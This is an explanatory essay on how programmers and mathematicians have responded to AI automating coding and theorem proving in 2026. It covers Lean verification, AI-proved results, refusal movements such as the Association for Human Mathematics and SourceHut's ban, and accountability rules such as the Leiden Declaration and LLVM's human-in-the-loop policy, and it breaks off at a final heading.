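# How programmers and mathematicians have responded to AI automation of their own work

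## The two occupations and what AI now does in them

Programmers write the instructions that computers carry out. Research mathematicians prove new theorems, which are statements that follow by logic alone from agreed starting points. During 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) became good at the central task of each occupation. AI systems write much of the world's new code, and they have proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades. Most of these systems come from a few AI labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the leading AI models. Programmers and mathematicians disagree about how to respond, and much of the disagreement comes from how each occupation earns its living.

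### Pay and credit

Most programmers work for an employer, who pays them for working software and owns the code. Hardly anyone minds who wrote a function first, as long as it runs and colleagues can fix it. Besides writing code, programmers find out what the customer needs, design the system, review each other's changes and look for bugs. Newcomers usually learn by doing small, well-specified tasks that senior colleagues give them.

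Some programmers also work unpaid on open-source projects, whose code is public. Outsiders can propose changes, called pull requests, which a maintainer reviews and accepts or rejects. Maintainers are often volunteers, who gain mostly reputation, a say over software they care about, and occasionally a job offer.

Most research mathematicians work at universities, which pay them a salary for teaching and research together. They don't sell their theorems. Universities hire and promote them largely on what they have proved, and credit for a theorem goes to whoever proved it first and published it under peer review, in which a journal asks other specialists to check the argument and judge its interest. A second proof of the same theorem gets much less credit, unless the method is new. Mathematicians usually complete a doctorate and a few temporary posts before, with luck, getting a tenure-track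 job, which leads to a permanent one. By July 2026 AI had settled three prominent open problems. Howlett (2026), in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, remarked that a few months earlier any one of them would have won a young mathematician a major publication and a tenure-track job.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been translating a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. (The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more.) In September 2026 an internal Anthropic model completed such a translation first, using an older proof. Buzzard congratulated the company in *FLT* (2026), a post on the blog Xena.

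Automation threatens programmers mainly with the loss of jobs. A mathematician with a permanent post will still have a salary next year even if AI proves the theorems, but could lose credit and a sense of purpose, and young mathematicians may lose their path into the profession. But an unpaid software maintainer, like a tenured professor, has no wage at risk, and a mathematician on a two-year contract has as much reason to worry about work as any programmer.

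### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little supervision. It combines a language model, a program that has learned to produce text and code from a vast body of examples, with ordinary software that lets the model open, search and edit files and run commands.

Suppose a user reports that the export button fails for large accounts. The model picks an action, such as searching the code for the export function. The surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which picks the next action. By repeating this loop, the agent finds the relevant files, reproduces the fault, edits the code and runs the project's tests. If a test fails, the agent uses the error message to try again. When every test passes, it submits a pull request. The agent works well mainly because of this feedback, since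 the error message from a wrong guess can improve the next one. Relying on tests is also a weakness, because they cover only what somebody thought to test, and code can pass them all and still be wrong.

Systems that look for proofs work in much the same way. As Pagel (2026) describes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, they use published mathematics to plan an approach, split the problem into smaller statements and look for a proof of each. They can make several attempts at once, while supervising agents compare the attempts and drop those that make no progress.

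### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians can use formal proof, which is a stricter check than a set of tests. A proof in a journal leaves out steps that an expert can fill in, but a formal proof includes every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, which takes so many steps that in practice a computer has to do it. Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura released in 2013, is both a programming language and a proof checker.

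Someone writing a formal proof first states the theorem in Lean, defining every term exactly, and then writes the proof. Many of the definitions come from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor 2026) gives the library's size as the main reason for using Lean. In *The Math Is Haunted*, the programmer Abramov (2025) shows the mechanics of a proof with a tiny theorem, that 2 equals 2. Someone who has no proof yet can write "sorry" in its place, and Lean will treat the goal as closed even though nothing has been proved. A finished proof contains no "sorry". Lean breaks it down into elementary steps, and a small trusted program called the kernel accepts or rejects them. The kernel applies the same check whether a person or a model wrote the proof, and however persuasive it sounds.

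The kernel cannot check whether the statement means what people take it to mean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example: a line of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but ranges over all natural numbers. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The line still compiles, although no proof of it ever would. A human has to read the statement, and for some theorems the definitions behind it run to thousands of lines.

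The largest test of all this came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly the statement already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted. Several independently written checkers had then accepted the proof, one of them in about 28 minutes, according to the log in Sutherland's (2026) *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Using several checkers guards against faults in any single one. This matters because people using AI models found a number of bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers during 2026, as Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann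 con leche*. Breitner's own checker, which was among those used on the Riemann proof, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

Until recently few mathematicians had time for any of this. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) uses a rule of thumb of forty hours of human work per textbook page, assumes that a research page takes twenty times as long, and estimates 132,800 hours for a 166-page OpenAI paper. OpenAI's system did the work in 17 hours. The factor of twenty is a guess, and the comparison is between human labour and machine running time, but a large error in either would not close the gap.

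### What AI did in 2026

- Over the year: the strongest coding agents reached the point where they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.
- May: an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Pagel notes that mathematicians had expected it to be true.
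- July: Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, about which maps built from polynomials have an inverse of the same kind. The counterexample was short enough for a social media post.
- 8 September: OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had shown that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. This was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) covers both the result and the controversy over credit that came with it.
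- 6 October: OpenAI released 722 papers in 372 groups, after trying about 4,000 problems, by the count in TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).
- 20 November: Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier-Stokes result the same day.
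- 4 December: OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Some spaces match the four-dimensional sphere in their topology and still differ from it in their smooth structure, as GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains.

Progress has been fast. On 21 May, Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that models could then produce proofs of at most three or four pages. The 166-page Navier-Stokes paper came less than four months later. Costs also fell. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for Navier-Stokes, whereas the average result in the October release took the equivalent of about three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service, by the company's account in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Most of those results each came from one prompt to one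 agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

If each group of October papers counts as one problem, the model made progress on roughly one problem in eleven. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. In around 38 cases that code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said it did. Three papers without Lean code have since been removed because of a sign error. Pagel also used Wikipedia's list of famous open problems, with some help from Claude, to count how many were solved each year. The count was about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none of them with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI. The 13 include a candidate theory in physics, so the figure is rough, but no earlier year in the count had a similar number.

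Kim Morrison's reaction to the December result gives some idea of the mood. Morrison had helped develop the theory behind one of OpenAI's two proofs, and was delighted. But only the other proof had a Lean version, so Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, suggested that this one might be nonsense: "That's how late 2026 mathematics works, isn't it?" Morrison then invited readers to use their AIs to formalise it.

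### Occupations as bundles of tasks

Economists usually study how automation affects workers by looking at tasks, and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out the standard model in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). In the model, an occupation is a bundle of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. Automation moves a task from people to machines, and the immediate result is displacement, a fall in demand for human labour in that task. But automation also makes output cheaper, and if customers buy more of it, employers need more people for the remaining tasks. New technology can also create new tasks that people do better than machines. Whether employment rises or falls depends on the sizes of these effects, which the model does not specify.

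If a programmer spends 40% of their time writing code and AI makes the writing four times faster, the other 60% of the work still takes as long as before. The time per unit of output falls from 1 to 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.7, so the programmer's output rises by 43%, since 1/0.7 is about 1.43.

| Case | Time per unit of output | Output per head | Programmers needed if demand is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1.0 | – | 100 |
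| AI writes code four times faster | 0.7 | +43% | 70 |
| The same, with checking that adds 0.2 | 0.9 | +11% | 90 |
| AI writes code in no time, no checking | 0.6 | +67% | 60 |

Employers need 30% fewer programmers if customers want the same amount of software as before, the same number if customers want 43% more, and additional programmers if demand grows beyond that.

Somebody has to check what the AI wrote, and if this adds 0.2 to the time per unit, the productivity gain shrinks from 43% to 11%. If it adds 0.3, the gain disappears. But checking is also a new task for people, so the hours it takes protect jobs even as they reduce the productivity gain. As the last row of the table shows, output per head cannot rise by more than 67% while AI speeds up only the writing, however good the AI gets. That limit rises with exposure (the share of an occupation's tasks that current AI can do or speed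 up), and coding agents already do some of the testing and fault-finding. Researchers have tried to measure the actual time savings and change in employment, but they disagree about both.

The model fits mathematicians less well. Their work includes choosing problems, finding proofs, writing them up, refereeing and teaching, but no customer buys more theorems when theorems get cheaper, and the number of posts depends mostly on student numbers and public budgets. Mathematicians get credit largely for finding a proof first, a task AI has begun to take over. Understanding and explaining AI's results could become new tasks. The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work that explains the ideas inside the Riemann proof, and OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops on understanding what its models have found. It is unclear whether explaining a machine's theorem will ever earn a young mathematician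 the credit that proving one used to.

Programmers and mathematicians have responded to AI in four main ways. Some keep it out of their own work or the projects they run. Others accept work made with AI only if a person understands it and takes responsibility for it. Many have adopted AI wholeheartedly and now see their job as choosing problems, directing the AI and judging its output. Some have used unions, open letters and boycotts to organise against the companies that build AI or the employers that deploy it.

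## The case for refusing AI

More than 100 mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics on 9 September 2026, the day after OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes result. The idea dated from a few weeks earlier, when Weinreich (2026), in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, called for total opposition to AI in mathematics and urged colleagues who agreed to find each other. Mathematicians responded with about 150 emails.

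The essay opens with a fairly ordinary paper, the kind that makes up most published mathematics. Ronnie Cheng had finished a proof in matroid theory, a branch of combinatorics, and before releasing it gave the same problem to an AI system called Danus. Cheng and two colleagues report that Danus proved the result without access to the paper and wrote up an equivalent proof. Weinreich concluded that AI threatened mathematicians' everyday work as well as their work on famous problems.

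### What the mathematicians have pledged

Membership of the Association for Human Mathematics is free, public and open to anyone in mathematical research from graduate students upwards. According to the association's *Members* page, every member commits not to provide commercial AI companies with "technical labor, mathematical knowledge, consultation, or publicity", and not to publish mathematical texts generated by AI, including referee reports and lecture notes. Members can also join an AI-free caucus, whose members don't prompt AI tools when they look for proofs, explore examples or pose research questions. Members outside the caucus may still ask a model for a proof, but they must write the paper themselves.

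The association had 1,008 members on 21 October, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026). Of these, 654 (65%) were in the caucus, about the same share as when the association had 808 members. Many more mathematicians are worried about the AI companies than have promised to stay away from them. Weinreich counted 8,000 signatures by late September on a statement of concern from winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

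On 7 October, the day after OpenAI's mass release of papers, the association pointed out in its *Statements* (2026) that mathematicians had not asked for this work. It accused OpenAI of ignoring the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, which nine leading mathematicians had set up in September to guide the companies. The group's first advice to AI labs was not to test advanced problems on internal models. The association called the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power", denied that it advanced mathematics, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

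Peter Scholze, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics and a Fields medallist, gives a more personal reason for working without AI. Mathematical ideas, "like children, must be nurtured and grow over the years", he said, as quoted in the University of Edinburgh's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*. Scholze doesn't want AI to educate his children, and for the same reason he thinks about his mathematics without it and avoids reading AI-generated text as best he can. In October he added that a mathematical education teaches people to think about a hard question for a long time, and that AI endangers this habit, as reported in Deutschlandfunk's *Peter Scholze will Lösung mathematischer Probleme nicht der KI überlassen* (2026). Better models would not weaken this reason, because even if a model could prove everything, relying on it would still deprive him of the years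 of thinking.

Vladimir Lazić of Saarland University goes further in *Where I stand on AI*, listing rules that also affect other people. He says he will not referee machine-written papers or submit to journals that let machines referee his work. He had mostly ignored AI until May 2026 because it had been solving problems he considered irrelevant to the progress of mathematics.

### Bans in software

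Unlike individual mathematicians, programmers who refuse AI can set conditions for everyone who uses the open-source projects or project-hosting sites they run.

SourceHut, a hosting site, announced in August 2026 that it would prohibit original content written with large language models. The rule took effect for new projects on 10 September and covers code, bug reports and emails. It also excludes software that has generative AI features. SourceHut still allows copies of outside projects with looser rules, such as Linux. It discourages private use of AI, for instance to review one's own code or look for security holes, but permits it if the user then writes the code. SourceHut will not use automated detection or punish past use. It relies on honesty and will suspend people who lie about what they used.

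Several projects restricted AI contributions earlier. The council of Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-generated contributions in April 2024, and the developers of the operating system NetBSD restricted them a month later. The developers of the programming language Zig don't accept AI-written code, bug reports or comments. Creative Commons, the non-profit known for its sharing licences, stopped accepting AI-generated code in its open-source projects in December 2025.

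When a project allows AI, opponents can petition against it or leave. In early 2026 a long-standing contributor to Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside the browser, submitted a pull request of about 19,000 lines written largely with AI, and other developers petitioned the project to keep such code out of its core. Users of the text editor Vim who objected to AI-assisted changes got Vim Classic, a fork, or separately maintained copy, of the editor. Anyone can start a fork without permission, but its maintainers then have to find or write their own fixes. If Vim's developers repair a security hole with AI, Vim Classic's maintainers have to repair it again by hand.

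### Copyright and provenance

Some programmers make the copyright argument out of anger, and others out of caution about legal risk. Models learned to program from code whose licences set conditions, such as crediting the author. "Copyleft" licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. A model may reproduce part of such code without indicating its source, so a contributor who submits the output cannot vouch for its origin. If a problem surfaces years later, the project has to find the code and replace everything built on it. NetBSD's developers therefore presume that AI-generated code is tainted, and require written approval before anyone adds it.

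People copy code too, and projects have always trusted contributors who say they haven't. Copyright also protects a program's text, not the idea behind it, so a model that has absorbed general patterns and writes something new may take no more from its sources than a well-read programmer does. The refusers can answer that programmers usually know what they had open on the screen when they wrote a function, whereas the user of a model cannot know what it drew on. This is a decent reason for caution in a project that could not afford a lawsuit, but a weaker one for a ten-line bug fix that could hardly be written any other way.

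SourceHut makes the angrier version of the argument, which would hold even if every court found the training legal. It says the companies took open-source code against its authors' wishes and now charge for a reworked form of it, while keeping the models proprietary and giving little back to the community. SourceHut's example is chardet, a library rewritten with a language model to get around its copyleft obligations. Such rewriting makes it easy for others to drop the one condition on which copyleft authors gave their work away.

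Open-source programmers do get something back for their code. SourceHut itself acknowledges that language models find real bugs, including security bugs, and that open-source software has become more robust as a result. Whether this is a fair exchange depends on what the programmers wanted in return. Someone who published code so that anybody could use it has less to complain about than someone who chose copyleft to keep companies from making it proprietary.

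Mathematicians cannot copyright a theorem, but they have a similar worry about credit. In *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, Tasmin Chu, a graduate student at Caltech, argues that a mathematician who shares a half-finished idea now risks having someone with a language model finish it first. The safe choices are to publish quickly and badly, or to work alone for years and release a 100-page monograph. Abstaining from AI does not protect mathematicians from this risk, because other people can still use models to finish their ideas. This may be why Chu wants a moratorium on asking language models to prove new theorems, not just personal restraint.

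### Environmental and social harm

SourceHut admits that AI-heavy projects use too much of its computing capacity, but says its reasons are mainly political and ethical. Its first concern is the climate. It estimates that planned AI infrastructure will need about as much electricity as India, which would take clean power that other sectors need or keep fossil plants running. It argues that engineers have a duty to cut emissions where they have institutional power, and that they have such power over a hosting site's terms of service. It also lists social harms, including badly paid work on training data, a growing gap between rich and poor, surveillance and deportations, and chatbot users driven to psychosis or suicide.

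The electricity figure covers all planned AI infrastructure, and SourceHut gives no estimate of the share used to write code. A small hosting site will not measurably change the total. SourceHut calls its rule a "small contribution" and also aims to give people who share these concerns somewhere to work. Its comparison with petrol cars is reasonable, since a useful thing can still do too much harm.

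SourceHut's terms fit the carbon argument poorly, though. They ban patches generated by a language model but permit private security scans with one, and both use electricity. If carbon were the main concern, the terms would distinguish heavy use from light use. Instead they distinguish by whether a model wrote the contribution, which makes more sense as a defence of open-source culture.

A bigger difficulty is weighing the harms against benefits that nobody can list yet. The economist Tyler Cowen raised this against the Fields medallists' statement. He finds the prospect of AI taking over economic reasoning personally disturbing, but in *The mathematicians rebel against AI* (Cowen 2026) he expects enormous benefits for economic science that its current practitioners mostly can't foresee. Creative Commons had already complained that, in its experience, the case for adopting AI tools relied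 too often on possible future benefits and the fear of missing out. That complaint was somewhat weaker by late 2026, because people could already see benefits such as solved problems and repaired security holes. A refuser now has to argue that the harms outweigh these benefits.

### Complicity with the companies

A mathematician could accept AI as a tool and still refuse to help the companies that make it. Weinreich argues for refusing because these companies aim to automate AI research itself and build something that outcompetes people, which some of their own leaders have said could end in disaster. In Weinreich's account, the companies need impressive scientific results to keep the public from dwelling on this danger. Mathematics suits them because it requires almost no physical work and has a reputation for being incredibly hard. They can also give theorems away without losing revenue,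 and they already employed mathematicians who knew which problems carried prestige. Weinreich concludes that mathematicians who work with a lab or praise its results help to promote a dangerous project, and that if it goes wrong, the public will judge mathematicians by who paid them.

The Association for Human Mathematics also charges in its founding text that the industry chose mathematics to advertise its products, whatever the consequences for the discipline. Weinreich cites First Proof as an example of how money impairs judgement. The project, in which mathematicians set out to evaluate AI-generated proofs neutrally, took funding from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models it was testing. Its directors worked unpaid, but some of the donations funded research grants for the referees.

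Many mathematicians reply that the technology exists whatever they think of it. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, compares AI to nuclear weapons, arguing that debating whether they are good or bad helps less than preventing their use to destroy civilisation. On this view, people who know the subject should work inside the AI companies. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July, announced a leave from academia to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

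Events since September also suggest that a boycott won't slow the labs. In the three months after the association's launch, the labs settled the Riemann hypothesis and the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Most of OpenAI's October results needed only one prompt, so mathematicians have little labour to withhold.

Weinreich rejects the belief that mathematicians must go along with this, calling it "determinism". AI labs can produce theorems without the profession's help, but mathematicians decide who gets a post, what a journal accepts and which work wins a prize. Chu wants mathematicians to use these powers, for instance by sending machine mathematics to separate journals, and opposes negotiating with the companies. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) agrees with her about the source of the profession's power, but not about refusing to negotiate.

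So the boycott is better suited to denying AI companies prestige than to limiting what their systems can do. A proof that Lean has checked is correct whether or not mathematicians approve of it, but a company that wants to impress the public still benefits from experts who explain why the result matters. The boycott can also be defended without showing that it has any effect, because people may decline to take part in something they think is wrong even when it will go ahead without them. This defence justifies individual members of the association in refusing, but it doesn't support the hope, which many of them also have, of changing how the technology develops.

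### Reviewing code as an investment in people

Creative Commons' *Avoiding generative AI development tools* rests partly on productivity. Its technology team cited a 2025 study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools, and an MIT report that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Those figures describe tools from 2025 or earlier, and coding agents have improved so much since then that the figures can't justify a ban at the end of 2026. The team's other two reasons hold up better. It would be reluctant to use tools built in harmful ways even if they helped. Newcomers who join through mentoring schemes such as Google Summer of Code also come to learn the underlying technologies, which AI tools don't teach them.

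Zig's developers base their whole case against AI on how it affects new contributors. A maintainer could often write a small fix faster than review a beginner's attempt. Maintainers review the attempt anyway because some beginners learn from the comments, keep contributing and eventually become maintainers. If a beginner passes the comments to a coding agent and submits whatever it returns, the maintainer has spent time on the review but the beginner has learned little.

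Suppose a maintainer takes three hours to review a newcomer's fix but could have written it in one. If one newcomer in ten stays and later saves the project 100 hours, each review saves ten hours on average, well above the two extra hours it takes. If only one in a hundred stays, because the rest were passing messages between the maintainer and an AI, each review saves one hour on average, and the project loses an hour overall.

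Zig's argument would hold even if AI-written patches were flawless, because a maintainer who wanted them could prompt a model directly instead of going through a contributor. Of the refusers' arguments, this one is therefore the hardest for better models to overturn.

The case for refusing AI has limits. Some newcomers learn a great deal by asking AI to explain unfamiliar code, and a ban on AI-written patches may turn them away along with those who learn nothing. Some patches are also worth accepting even if the contributor never returns. A project that rejects a correct fix for a security hole because a model wrote it leaves its users exposed until somebody writes another. SourceHut's terms partly avoid this problem by allowing contributors to find the hole with AI and then write the fix by hand.

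Defenders of a blanket ban can reply that good AI work isn't labelled as such. Somebody has to read all of it to find the good part, and projects are short of maintainers' reading time. This problem also arises with established contributors, whom a project doesn't need to train. In the Node.js dispute, one of them submitted 19,000 lines, which would take more than 60 hours to read at 300 lines an hour. A limit on the size of pull requests would deal with that particular burden, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

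### The risk of falling behind

Refusing AI may hurt a mathematician's career. Matthew Baker has used AI to prove and formalise new theorems, write software and proofread exams, and a colleague who does all this unaided will probably produce less. Weinreich answers that mathematicians have never really valued output for its own sake. They invite each other to speak about whatever they proved last, important or not. Graduate students largely choose their own problems. Mathematicians prize a hard problem partly for the research it provokes, and a problem's importance often discourages them from competing over it. They value the practice of mathematics, and a paper certifies that its author has practised it and understood something completely.

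An AI-written paper is not evidence of its human author's ability. Weinreich compares the author to a chess novice who plays two grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other. The novice is sure to get either a win and a loss or two draws, but deserves no credit for the win. If this is right, the best mathematicians will have to avoid AI to keep showing each other what they can do. Departments could help by reserving posts for people who don't use AI and giving AI-free papers more weight in promotion.

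András Juhász of Oxford, who admits he fears for mathematicians' jobs, including his own, thinks arguments like this confuse the profession's worries with the purpose of research. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he writes that he wants to protect people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but not to keep problems unsolved "merely to protect a familiar way of working". He thinks the goal should be more public knowledge, whoever or whatever discovers it, because the public pays for mathematics and has no particular stake in how mathematicians rank each other.

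In practice, a premium on AI-free papers would also reward people who lie, because no committee can tell whether an author used AI. Weinreich avoids this problem with another proposal, which would let anyone who shows full command of a result to a sceptical audience claim co-ownership of it, even after publication. The demonstration might take as long as a graduate course for a single paper. The proposal would work just as well for a theorem that a machine had proved, which makes it an odd fit with total opposition to AI and perhaps the most useful idea in the essay.

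Young mathematicians who abstain from AI carry most of the risk until departments change how they hire. Scholze can work without AI and lose nothing that matters to his career, but a postdoc in the AI-free caucus is counting on hiring committees to start valuing abstention before the contract ends. Peter Sarnak of Princeton told Xinhua, in *Acclaimed mathematician stresses human understanding of math in AI era* (2026), that he thinks the upheaval could settle within a year or two, possibly with the field split between traditionalists who avoid AI and experimentalists who use machines on a large scale. The postdoc's choice will work out only if the traditionalists keep enough jobs to offer.

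## The case for allowing AI if a human answers for the work

Many programmers and mathematicians who worry about AI still don't want to ban it. They would accept a patch or a proof made with AI if a named person understands it, discloses the tool and takes responsibility. If the work is wrong, that person must answer questions and fix it, as if they had written every line.

People who favor allowing AI on this condition do so partly because they doubt that a ban would work. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that also maintains open-source software, considers AI so widely used that a blanket ban is "impractical to enforce". It instead requires contributors to its projects to understand the code they submit, write the comments and documentation themselves, and disclose their use of AI. EFF's main worry is that maintainers will end up rewriting code that its contributors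 never understood.

A ban on AI is hard to enforce because maintainers usually can't establish how somebody wrote a piece of code. If the rule is instead that contributors must answer for their code, maintainers can ask any contributor to explain it, whatever tools they used. This rule also allows good work that a ban would exclude. Linebender, a group of open-source graphics projects, decided against a ban for this reason, although its maintainers complain that AI submissions take little effort to make and a lot to review.

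### The Leiden Declaration

The fullest version of this position in mathematics is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues 2026), which appeared on 2 June, a few weeks after AI disproved the unit distance conjecture. It grew out of a conference at Leiden University's Lorentz Center in September 2025. The roughly 60 participants included philosophers, historians and social scientists as well as mathematicians and computer scientists. Sixteen of them spent the next eight months drafting the 11-page text, with comments from other mathematicians. *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman 2026) quotes one of the drafters, the anthropologist Rodrigo Ochigame, who described "a long, arduous process with a lot of lively discussion".

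The working group named five values of mathematical research and a threat to each.

| What mathematicians value | How AI threatens it |
|---|---|
| Proofs give certainty and explain why a result is true | Models produce convincing arguments with errors that are hard to spot, which puts more pressure on referees |
| Named authors get credit for results and answer for their correctness | Models often don't cite the work they draw on, and developers trained many of them on material whose licences never anticipated AI, or in breach of copyright |
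| Anyone can check an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment | Hiring and funding may come to favour AI use, at the expense of people who lack access or refuse it |
| Experts judge work by its depth, difficulty and significance | Companies announce results in press releases and blog posts, often without a paper |
| Mathematicians choose their own questions and build up understanding | Companies draw research towards problems that suit AI, and the field may lose understanding for good |

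The third pair fits loosely, since the threat concerns money and access more than checking proofs. The group's account of the first threat has become outdated fastest. It described the technology as of May 2026, and by November several independent checkers had accepted a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But the group had already pointed out that formal proofs are also vulnerable to errors in the translation between what the computer checks and what people mean.

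The Leiden Declaration gives its most detailed recommendations to individual mathematicians. They should add a section to their papers that discloses the tools and computing resources they used, including proof assistants such as Lean. The human authors alone are responsible for the arguments and for complete and accurate citations, and no AI system should receive credit. Because models are bad at naming their sources, authors should try to find the earlier work behind a result, and say so if they can't attribute it satisfactorily. The declaration leaves each mathematician to decide whether to use AI, but asks them to consider whether a smaller or non-proprietary system would do, and whether protecting these values might be worth getting results later.

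The group wants mathematical organisations and funders to write rules for publishing and refereeing. These might require a human description of the central arguments in a machine proof, or a formal proof where appropriate. It also wants organisations to insist on peer-reviewed publication, provide legal help to mathematicians who deal with companies, and support research laboratories independent of industry. It asks governments to regulate AI companies, strengthen authors' rights, pay for public computing, and consult experts instead of relying on press releases. It says companies that work with mathematicians should follow the same standards as academics and let their staff speak openly about company policy.

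Mathematicians can do little to enforce that last part. The group concedes that they have no recognised role in corporate decisions, and four months later OpenAI released 722 papers in a single day.

The International Mathematical Union, the field's main global body, endorsed the declaration from the start. The Royal Dutch Mathematical Society, the Mathlib Initiative and an institute for computer-aided reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University have also endorsed it. It has at least 4,445 signatories, over four times the Association for Human Mathematics' membership in October. But signing is a much smaller commitment than giving up AI-written papers, and some signatories work in other fields. In Leiden University's press release, Peter Scholze, who works without AI, called the declaration "wonderful", and Kevin Buzzard, who formalises proofs by computer, also praised it. A text that leaves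 the choice of tools open is easier for both of them to support.

Journals and societies set any binding rules. Many journals and publishers already have guidelines on disclosing AI use, but they haven't settled on a common form. The American Mathematical Society, the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics and the International Mathematical Union's publishing committee have each issued their own material. The London Mathematical Society's summary of the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) refers readers to the society's policy on AI and publications. These rules also cover referees. If a publisher lets referees use AI, the working group wants them to explain how they used it and take responsibility for any significant recommendation.

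### LLVM's rule

LLVM is an open-source collection of tools for building compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. Its developers had always received some contributions that wasted their time, but had managed without a formal policy. According to LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, the volume of these contributions grew over 2025 as people used language models to produce them, and the project adopted a rule in January 2026.

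Under the rule, contributors may use any tool they like but must read and review everything a model has written before asking another person to look at it. The contributor always counts as the author and is fully accountable. The rule applies to design proposals, bug reports and review comments as well as code.

LLVM therefore bans agents that act in its online spaces without human approval. A person has to read each change and decide whether to send it. The project council has since approved one exception, a bot that maintains some of the build files.

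Contributors must also be able to answer questions about their work during review. LLVM strongly recommends that they write their own pull request descriptions, covering the reasons for the change, its expected effect and anything they are unsure of. It expects less confidence from newcomers and advises them to start with changes small enough to understand fully.

The LLVM project requires contributors to label substantial amounts of generated content, for instance with a line beginning "Assisted-by". The label is meant to help reviewers, and the project does not plan to track which parts of its code came from a model.

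LLVM bans AI use on issues marked "good first issue", which are small, non-urgent tasks set aside for people learning the code. The ban applies even to contributors who understand and disclose everything. Zig's developers apply the same reasoning to their whole project, but LLVM limits it to the tasks where teaching matters most. The Leiden Declaration reserves no problems for beginners, although the working group thinks the threats often fall hardest on students and early-career mathematicians.

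Finally, a contribution has to be worth the effort of reviewing it. A maintainer who thinks a pull request isn't can post a standard reply asking for more justification, and can label the request "extractive" so that other reviewers spend less time on it. If the contributor doesn't improve it, moderators can lock the conversation. LLVM admits that nobody can weigh benefit against effort objectively, and leaves the judgement to its maintainers. Contributors are responsible for having the right to submit their code, and putting someone else's code through a model does not remove the copyright.

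LLVM took some of its wording from a draft for Fedora, a version of Linux. Webpack, a widely used tool for packaging JavaScript, has since adopted several passages almost unchanged.

### One pull request under LLVM's rule

In an invented example, simpler than any change LLVM still needs, Ana wants the compiler to replace (x × 8) / 8 with x, which would save two operations. Her coding agent writes the change and some tests, and the tests pass.

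Before sending it, Ana reads the code and sees that it applies to every whole number. But a computer stores numbers in a fixed number of bits, and an 8-bit number without a sign cannot exceed 255. If x is 32, then 32 × 8 = 256, which wraps around to 0. Dividing that by 8 gives 0, but the new code would give 32. The agent had tested only values below 32.

Ana restricts the change to multiplications that cannot overflow. She then runs Alive2, a tool that checks whether an optimisation preserves a program's meaning, and attaches the resulting proof. LLVM treats such a proof as strong evidence of value and correctness. She labels the code as AI-assisted and writes the description herself. When a reviewer asks why the restriction is there, she gives the example of 32. So far the pull request meets every clause.

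The pull request would have failed if the agent had opened it without Ana's approval, or if the task had been a "good first issue", however good the code was. If Ana had sent the first version unread, she would have broken the central clause and left the reviewer to find the bug. She would also have broken it by pasting the reviewer's question into a model and posting the answer unread, though the reviewer might never have known. Even the corrected version would not be worth an hour of review if real programs hardly ever contain this pattern.

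### How Linux dropped its AI label

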